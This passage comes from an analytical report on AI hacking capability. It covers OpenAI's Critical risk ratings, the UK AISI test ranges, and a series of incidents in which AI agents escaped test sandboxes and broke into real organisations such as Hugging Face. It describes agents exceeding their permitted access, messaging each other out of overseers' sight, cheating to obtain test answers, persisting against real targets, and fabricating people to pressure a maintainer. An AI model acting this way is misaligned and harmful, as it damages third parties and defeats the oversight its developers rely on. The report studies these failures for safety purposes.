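| No human helped, and the budget and harness could have been better | Harder |

The router fault is the most awkward of these for UK AISI because its own review had missed it. The models were supposed to break into computers on the outer edge of the network first, but the fault let them skip this stage. UK AISI called the result a position of "assumed compromise", as if somebody had already got the models inside. The test is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in.

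The fault can't easily explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, because Sol presumably had the same advantage. Real attackers also often get inside by other means, such as a stolen password. The Astra models had no password, so in that respect they were worse off than such an attacker. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, was right to put the starting position first. But he also called Zero Energy a "weakly defended company network", which is how UK AISI had described The Last Ones.

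The lack of a security team limits the result even more. Nobody was watching Zero Energy, whereas a well-staffed company would have time during a 15-hour attack to notice the intruder and shut it out. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results don't show that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". They also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

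Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. Many companies have weaker defenses than Zero Energy, though they have staff who might respond to an alarm. The NCSC called the results "a major step change" and urged companies to review their defenses.

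Safeguards are an obstacle for users of OpenAI's public service, but they offer little protection once anyone can download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards. Haigh cited UK AISI's estimate that such open-weight models lag the best ones by four to six months, and he expected them to match the Astra models in hacking during 2027. UK AISI had been more cautious in earlier work, warning that the gap did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

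Zero Energy also can't establish how the Astra models compare with Anthropic's. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the tests showed the Astra models were "far more capable" than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That is plausible, but Mythos Preview's published results come from easier ranges, and UK AISI said it expected to test other companies' models in the future.

Antani's claim that AI attackers fail on defended networks is too broad, because strong settings and automated protection did not stop the Astra models. The claim may still hold for networks with decoys and people who respond to alarms. UK AISI plans to fix the router and run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should show whether the models can get in unaided. To test the rest of Antani's claim, UK AISI would also have to give the network a security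 team.

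## OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" cyber risk levels

UK AISI and Irregular report how often a model completes a task, whereas OpenAI assigns its own models to risk levels. A level is partly a claim about what a model can do and partly a decision about which precautions OpenAI will take. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest level on its scale, and began releasing it two days later.

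### The definitions and who applies them

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a post from December 2025, defines a High model as one that can build "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or meaningfully help people carry out complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A hardened system is one whose owner has switched on extra protections and closed the easy ways in. A model that works only as a skilled assistant can reach High but not Critical, which requires it to do the work alone. Neither definition specifies how many systems count as "many" or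 how much protection makes a system "hardened".

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership decides whether they are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines the levels, the company may not release a High model until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model must have safeguards that meet this standard during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

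A Critical rating therefore doesn't require OpenAI to withhold a model. The full headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that the company "releases it anyway", as if the release contradicted the warning. The framework allows the release if the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are.

### From "could reach" to "meets"

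OpenAI's wording became firmer over the year.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Future models | Planning as though each one could reach High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Cannot rule out" Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Meets Critical |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Treated as High |
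| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Meet Critical |

OpenAI's December warning was a forecast based on rising capture-the-flag (CTF) scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The forecast came true within two months, but only in the sense that OpenAI began treating one of its own models as High.

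GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model before Astra, also stayed at High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, it could find flaws and build parts of exploits but failed to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer confidently say the same of Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests and expert opinion, and published no scores.

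The November designations come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and from Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, which covers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security professionals. OpenAI's cheaper line of models, Sol, went from High to Critical in eight weeks. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has no level above Critical, so the label can't show how much more dangerous each new model is. He thought the tests showed a moderate improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but Irregular's results showed none.

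### What "cannot rule out" means

Precautions may make sense when a company can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, even if the model probably lacks it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $500 million of damage if the model has the ability. On average they are worth the money if the chance that it has the ability is above 2%, the cost divided by the damage. At a 4% chance, the company should pay for the safeguards, although the model is 24 times as likely to lack the ability as to have it. In a case like this, anyone who concludes from the safeguards that the model has the ability will usually be wrong.

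Whether a company can rule out Critical also depends on how hard its tests are. OpenAI has retired the CTF tasks it used to assess the High level because its models had solved nearly all of them. A company may therefore be unable to rule out Critical because its model is very strong or because its tests are too easy. Outsiders could not tell from the August announcement which reason applied.

Headlines about OpenAI's December warning varied in how much of its uncertainty they kept. OpenAI had written that it was planning "as though" new models could reach High. Profit's *OpenAI warns upcoming AI models may pose “high” cybersecurity risk* (2025), a copy of a Reuters report, kept the uncertainty, while Axios used "likely pose". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) dropped the hedge, though the article itself still said that the models "might" have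 these abilities.

Some outlets were more careful in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) also said that this was not a final verdict.

In September OpenAI itself dropped the hedge, and two other misreadings became possible. Axios wrote in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's label describes the model's ability, and the company claims that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for release. SecurityWeek's headline, *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, could suggest that no company had built such a model before,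 but the article explains that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the level. Anthropic had already reported in April that Mythos Preview escaped a browser's sandbox, much as Astra later did in OpenAI's tests.

### Does Astra belong at Critical?

The strongest evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from two experiments by the company's own security experts. The experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. They then supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could use the web and up to 64 helper agents.

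In the first experiment, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combine them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The experts then realized that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which it did in another 12 hours. In the second experiment, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one of them to give an ordinary user account full control.

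These results fit most of the zero-day definition, but they don't establish "many", because OpenAI doesn't say how many targets its experts tried. Two successes out of two targets would be stronger evidence than two out of twenty. OpenAI also withheld the products' names because some systems may still be unpatched. That is a good reason, but without the names, outsiders can't check how well protected the targets were.

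In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest. Its failure against fully hardened targets seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that it broke into a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly, or Astra may have done worse in Irregular's tests because it had no internet access.

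Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench appears to be a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* gives as 78.5%. But OpenAI suspects that Astra's score is inflated, because the model may have seen some of the benchmark's old vulnerabilities in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, so it recalled a different published one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two zero-days that nobody had told it about.

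In September, OpenAI had less evidence about complete attacks. Astra completed 9 of Irregular's 10 long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. UK AISI's later result on Zero Energy makes the label more plausible, though no security team was defending that network.

The label would look too high if outside testers chose, say, twenty hardened products in advance and repeated OpenAI's procedure, and Astra broke only one or two. It would also look too high if the browser's maker found that the exploit depended on unusual settings.

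Evidence could also show that OpenAI rated earlier models too low. The system card gives no results for GPT-5.6 Sol in the two expert-led experiments, so readers can't tell whether it would have failed them. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that a specialized version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, found three critical flaws in a database and more than 400 operating system kernel flaws that could let a user gain extra privileges. OpenAI still rated it High, probably because researchers were working with the model and a Critical model has to work without them. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in a break-in at Hugging Face that nobody had ordered. The break-in doesn't prove the rating was wrong, because a stronger unreleased model was also involved and Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target.

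OpenAI's published evidence shows that Astra is far better at hacking than its predecessor, but outsiders cannot use it to confirm that Astra crossed the risk threshold. The system card's cyber section gives no cutoffs, so the decision rests on OpenAI's judgment of the evidence as a whole. The biology section does give provisional cutoffs for several tests. For example, Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, where the cutoff was 0.60.

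It is even harder to check whether the safeguards are sufficient, because OpenAI published only a summary of its internal safeguards report. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get around its training, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test did not include the additional filters that OpenAI uses in its products. Four outside firms attacked the model with its filters in place and found no way around them that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

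### Restricted access for defenders

The public version of Astra helps with tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but refuses to write exploits, which defenders often need to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. OpenAI addresses this with Daybreak, a program for vetted security professionals. Shivam lists identity checks, secured accounts, monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations among the program's conditions.

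Blue, one of Daybreak's two tiers, gives members OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration exploits with the public safeguards and 92% with Blue access. For authorized simulated attacks, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Blue access, Astra completed only 3.5% of a set of more sensitive requests that OpenAI meant to keep out of this tier.

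Red access is for specialized models and more offensive work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of sensitive requests, compared with 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access. This mostly measures willingness, since a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have fulfilled the request. The magazine also wrote that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task, but The Next Web found two exceptions in OpenAI's own results. In one, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and reporting flaws.

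Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue closes a gap that had kept Hugging Face's staff from using the best models while they responded to the break-in. Others think the tier is still too restrictive. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers feel at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. OpenAI has since become stricter in one respect. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to offer the model with reduced refusals only to the smaller group approved for Red.

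### Restraint or advertisement

If the label is a form of restraint, it should place some burden on OpenAI. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring Astra for unauthorized actions has a "significant compute cost". The safeguards also sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work that is unrelated to security.

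It is hard to say how much of this disruption the label caused. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, not because of Astra's rating. Astra came out 27 days after the August warning, but OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

The case that OpenAI's risk warnings are advertising rests mainly on their timing and presentation. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after the warning about Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the company opened Daybreak to more partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco, at the same time. The safety overview for Astra begins by calling it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and gives its Critical rating in the next sentence.

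GPT-6 Cyber's rating also came with impressive results. OpenAI said the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla rated high severity. According to Business Today, it also helped researchers build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. The Vanguard USA reports that TechCrunch described the same work as preparing patches for 948 "potential issues", which is a much weaker claim about offensive ability. The results serve as advertising for the product, but the repairs also benefit people who never buy it.

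Executives at rival companies are poor judges of each other's motives because they have their own interests, as Yann LeCun did when he attacked Anthropic's report on GTG-1002. His complaint was about lobbying rather than sales, and he offered no evidence about how well any model could hack.

A risk warning can impress a company's customers even if it also costs the company money. OpenAI's pauses in August are fairly good evidence of restraint, because it could have had the publicity without them. The Critical label alone is weaker evidence, since it no longer seems to delay a launch for long. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber and both GPT-6.2 models, all rated Critical, within about two weeks. OpenAI now shows restraint mostly by limiting who may use the models with fewer refusals.

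## Attacks and accidental break-ins outside the laboratory

OpenAI restricts who may use its least restricted models, but those limits don't apply to its own tests, in which it makes a model less likely to refuse so that it can measure how well the model hacks. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which are copies of its models working alone on long tasks, escaped one such test and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since admitted that their models also hacked real companies during tests. Nobody had ordered these attacks. The Hugging Face attack is better documented than any known use of AI by criminals or spies.

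### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 16 July, before any AI company had claimed the attack, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had moved through several of its internal networks over a weekend. The company concluded from a log of more than 17,000 actions that an autonomous AI system had run the attack "end to end", though it did not know which model. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model. They had been taking ExploitGym, the test of exploit-building.

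METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages on an improvised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not check OpenAI's own technical report or study the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself, so outsiders must rely mostly on the company's account of the damage there.

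According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained working credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets. The harm to Hugging Face's customers was much smaller. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, cited by the security vendor Elastic, the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to hacking tests, in five datasets. NPR had reported in August that Hugging Face stopped the agents before they got the solutions. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

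The limited damage reflects the agents' goal, which was to pass a test, more than the limits of their ability. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. A criminal with the same access could have locked the servers or sold the credentials.

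### Skill and neglect in the same case

OpenAI's first account described its test environment as "highly isolated". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the agents had no direct internet access but shared a software installation service that did. In May they began using this service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI rebuilt the service after it crashed in early July, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways out.

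OpenAI had also written in July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true, but the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI connected the alert to the announcement the next day.

OpenAI's mistakes went beyond monitoring. In one training run, agents had received rewards after getting around the limits of their environment, which may have taught the research model to do the same in tests. OpenAI had also given the agents some of ExploitGym's unsolvable tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach a failure of security and equally a failure of alignment, meaning that the models did not act as their developers intended.

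Even so, the agents showed skill. They found unknown flaws in the software-installation service and in Hugging Face's systems, and combined them with exposed credentials into a complete intrusion. Unlike the operators of UK AISI's ranges, Hugging Face had staff who responded, but they stopped the attack only after the agents had gone far into the network. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The case counts against Snehal Antani's claim that AI attackers do badly in actively defended networks, although it fits his view that they are easy to notice, since most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed.

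The incident is weaker evidence that such an attack is cheap. Hundreds of agents worked on it for days, and OpenAI says that the agents mainly responsible used an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort". A criminal would have to pay for that computing, whereas OpenAI's agents used the company's own.

The break-in also casts some doubt on test scores. Many agents had worked out the hidden strings for their ExploitGym tasks by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI's version did not check this and would have accepted the cheated answers. Unless OpenAI removed them, its ExploitGym results from these runs would overstate how many exploits the models had built.

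### Open connections at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them had led to break-ins at three organizations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which provided the test environments, knew that the machines were online.

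In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized that the company was real but continued. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One was at a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to gain further access. A third, internal model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

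Anthropic says that Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. A model that can log in with a weak password doesn't need to build an exploit, so these cases neither support nor contradict what Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic has not named the victims, so outsiders can't ask them what happened. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

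Meta made a similar admission on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes both the Meta and the Anthropic cases to configuration errors. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) says that Irregular had set up the leaky environments for both companies and described the way out to the internet as "just easy to find". Meta would not say what its model had done to the victim. The only public information about harm comes from an unnamed source in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the company's internal systems. That could be worse than reading data, but neither Meta nor the victim appears to have confirmed the change.

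Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Both methods are very simple, and many human attackers could have used them.

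Irregular's mistakes with these environments don't show that its results for GPT-6 Astra are wrong. But a model with internet access can look up tools and answers, so a tester who doesn't know about the connection may misread the score.

More cases came out as OpenAI reviewed its records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government portal for health statistics on 18 June. The government said the agent did not access personal information. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". The research lab Transluce also reported attempts to break into a Canadian government site in May and June, but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. These attempts were rudimentary and appear to have failed.

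### UK AISI's report on its own test

UK AISI had a related problem in July. As its *Incident Report* explains, the institute had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations.

In the worst incident, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to try to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. GitHub, which hosts the project, helped remove what the agent had left behind and confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken the site's rules, so part of the account has support from outside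 the institute.

Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. Part of this difference may be because the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so one agent's misconduct could raise the count for others.

The rate is also far higher than Anthropic's six in 141,006. UK AISI's task was hard, the internet was open by design, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the agents believe they could not succeed by permitted means. Anthropic's figure covers a much wider range of tests. Neither figure is a usable estimate of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. UK AISI also found the behavior in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty ones don't fully explain it. In October Anthropic said it had been "very difficult" to steer Mythos 5 away from the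 attack once it had begun, even after the model was told that it was dealing with real people.

### Embarrassment and advertising

| Case | Who has confirmed it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | The victim, OpenAI and, in part, outside investigators | Servers taken over; credentials, private code and test solutions accessed |
| OpenAI's agent at an Australian portal | The government and OpenAI | No personal information accessed |
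| Anthropic's models at three organizations | Anthropic | Credentials stolen, a database accessed, malicious code run on 15 systems |
| Meta's model at one company | Meta and Irregular | Undisclosed |
| Google's model at three companies | Google | Unauthorized access |
| Agents in UK AISI's test | UK AISI and, in part, GitHub and Anthropic | None found |

A company has little reason to invent a break-in by its own product. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Google kept quiet about its cases until a newspaper asked. The events therefore probably took place, but this is weaker evidence for each company's explanation of them. Although it is embarrassing for a developer to say either that its model was too clever to contain or that its staff left a connection open, the first explanation also advertises the model.

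OpenAI's July post includes some of this advertising. In it, OpenAI credits the models with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", says the incident shows that these abilities work in real-world settings, and encourages security teams to apply for access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis for security professionals, warned that such disclosures "double as capability marketing" and advised treating this one as marketing until somebody independently confirmed it. Hugging Face's logs and METR's investigation have since confirmed the main events.

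The same analysis called the agents' techniques mundane. Human attackers have long combined stolen credentials with unknown flaws, but finding several such flaws within days takes skill. To put the incident in perspective, the analysis added that the best models solved only 10 to 20% of the tasks in benchmarks such as ExploitGym and CyberGym. The CyberGym figure was far out of date, since Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% in April.

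Anthropic chose the other explanation and described its cases as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. That explanation does little to promote Claude's hacking skills but reflects better on its character. Anthropic lists several ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's and points out that only its newest model stopped when it recognized that a target was real. It concedes that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

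Some of the coverage made the models look more capable than the companies had claimed. The full headline of Osmonbekov's (2026) *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* describes Meta's agents as having "gone rogue", although Huo explains that the model did not hack its way out. When Google's cases became public, the programmer Willison (2026) joked that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench". The joke works because readers had begun to treat break-ins as a measure of ability. Break-ins are a misleading measure, because a company that properly sealed its tests would score zero however good its model was.

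### The case for carelessness

Critics saw the incidents as evidence of poor security rather than impressive models. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback by how long it took them to detect" the behavior and that the companies should have been watching in real time. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

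The organizations' own reports largely support them. Anthropic acknowledges it could have checked for internet connections before the tests and monitored the logs as they came in. UK AISI says it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI had weeks of warnings. The models reached the internet through an open connection in the Anthropic and Meta cases, and weak or exposed credentials largely explain how they got into the victims' systems in the Anthropic and Google cases.

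But carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because a model that is bad at hacking could have an open connection and not break into anything. Anthropic has run hacking tests since February 2025, and the earliest break-in it found dates from April 2026. Better models could explain the late start, though the faulty environments may also have been new. Skill mattered even more at Hugging Face, since the agents had to find flaws to get out of the test and into the company, and OpenAI's neglect gave them the time to do so.

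The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving. These include faked results and escapes from tests, so the number isn't a count of hacked companies. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. That would help distinguish the role of skill from that of neglect in cases like Meta's, about which almost nothing is public.

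### What criminals and states do with AI

The test break-ins show what models can do with a developer's computing budget and fewer refusals. Criminals and spies have to obtain a capable model, and either get around the safeguards on the best models or use weaker ones. They also have to gain enough from an attack to justify its cost.

In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to find a zero-day flaw. The claim covers only finding the flaw. The software's maker can confirm that the flaw exists, but AI's part is harder to confirm without the group's exchanges with the model, because a flaw looks the same however it was found. Google sells AI models and security services, so it has an interest in the subject, as Anthropic did when it reported on GTG-1002.

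A reported campaign against an Asian government in August 2026 is also hard to assess, since traces of a break-in rarely show what a model did. Elastic also lists JADEPUFFER, which it describes as "agentic ransomware", meaning that an AI agent handled the extortion. The MIT paper is a reason to check the evidence for such a label before counting the attack as AI-run.

Evidence from criminals' own discussions is less alarming. A study of crime forums led by the University of Edinburgh found that "dark AI" products (chatbots and similar tools marketed to criminals) had little effect up to the end of 2025. This is good evidence against claims that such products had already transformed crime. It is weaker evidence about groups that don't discuss their methods on forums, and it doesn't cover 2026 models such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced more than three months after the study period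 ended.

Guru, Moix and Klein examined accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. Few had used Claude to move between machines inside a network, a step that most complete intrusions require, so most of these users were probably getting help with smaller parts of an attack. This is a partial view of what attackers do with a leading model, because it covers only people whom Anthropic caught. Skilled attackers may be better at avoiding detection, and those who use open-weight models on their own computers would never appear in the sample.

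### Counting attacks

Figures for the total number of attacks can't fill this gap. CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI, a figure with the same weakness as MIT's 80%. Surveys of victims, such as Sophos's, can't show whether AI wrote the message that tricked an employee into giving up a password.

The time between the publication of a flaw and its first use by attackers is a more promising measure. If Antani is right that AI speeds up attacks on customers who haven't installed a security update, this time should shrink. But the average can also fall for other reasons, such as attackers adding easier targets. Suppose they exploit ten flaws in one year, each after 30 days. If the next year they exploit ten similar flaws just as slowly and ten easier ones after a day, the average drops from 30 days to 15.5. To see an effect of AI, a researcher would have to compare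 flaws of similar difficulty and rule out better conventional tools as the cause.

### How much the lack of visible attacks can show

The harm observed so far lags well behind the abilities that companies claim. AI agents carried out a complete intrusion into a real company, Hugging Face, but known criminal use seems more like familiar work done faster. The claims may exaggerate what models can do outside favorable conditions. It may also be that the best models are restricted, expensive or new, while stolen passwords still work well enough for most criminals. Harm also depends on the attacker's goal. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, used their control of production servers to look for help with a test.

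Attacks may also happen without anyone knowing. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic contacted had noticed a break-in by Claude. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching its own logs, and criminals don't publish their logs. The public learned of Google's cases about four months after they occurred, and of the Australian case after three.

How much the lack of reports shows depends on how often outsiders recognize an AI-run attack. If they recognized one in twenty, there would be a 36% chance of hearing about none of 20 such attacks, but less than a 1% chance of hearing about none of 100. The lack of reports would then be good evidence that there had not been 100 or more attacks, but it would not rule out a few dozen. Nobody knows the real rate, and it is probably lower for spies, who try to stay hidden, than for ransomware gangs, who announce themselves to the victim.

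This uncertainty doesn't support predictions of disaster either. The public record could look the same whether there were many hidden AI attacks or very few, so it isn't evidence that there were many.

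## How a company's claim becomes an argument for an arms race

Little is publicly documented about AI-run attacks, so people who argue about AI and national security rely heavily on what companies say their models could do. In September 2026 the defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ranked 18 AI models by hacking ability. Having watched one model reliably take over a test network, the firm concluded that the United States needs "cyber overmatch". Overmatch is a military term for an advantage so large that an opponent can't respond effectively.

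Several steps separate that result from a recommendation about national power, and claims by Anthropic and OpenAI have gone through many of the same ones. A company tests its own product or designs its own test, chooses which results to stress, and limits who can check them. Journalists then shorten the result, and people who want a particular policy cite the short version.

### From the test to the headline

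On 1 September, OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench along with its concern that the model might have seen the old flaws used in the test during training. On 3 September, OpenAI wrote in the opening passage of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ExploitBench, and did not mention the concern there. The system card still included it, but a journalist on launch day would probably start with the announcement.

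Scores on OpenAI's second test, which uses newer flaws, depend heavily on the settings the company picks. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared successive versions of the launch page. The listed score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it might go back to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Both scores may be correct, but the ratio of Astra's score to Sol's is about twice as large when Sol's is 5.5%. The change to 11.5% made Astra look less impressive, so it is poor evidence of an attempt to deceive.

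Companies also publish unflattering results. Patience (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that Astra's system card documents a decline in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Anthropic disclosed that two flaws accounted for nearly all of Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits. Both results appeared in long technical documents, while the announcements led with the models' strengths.

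When a company restricts access to a model, fewer people can test its claims about it. Qiaeru's commentary *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) argues that OpenAI copied Anthropic's approach to Mythos Preview when it gave the full version of Astra first to a small group that included the US government. Both companies had good security reasons to restrict access, but skeptics who can't use a model can't show that it fails, and most of those who can use it are partners or customers. Restrictions may also keep out skeptics more reliably than intruders. According to Qiaeru, a group on the chat service Discord reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access.

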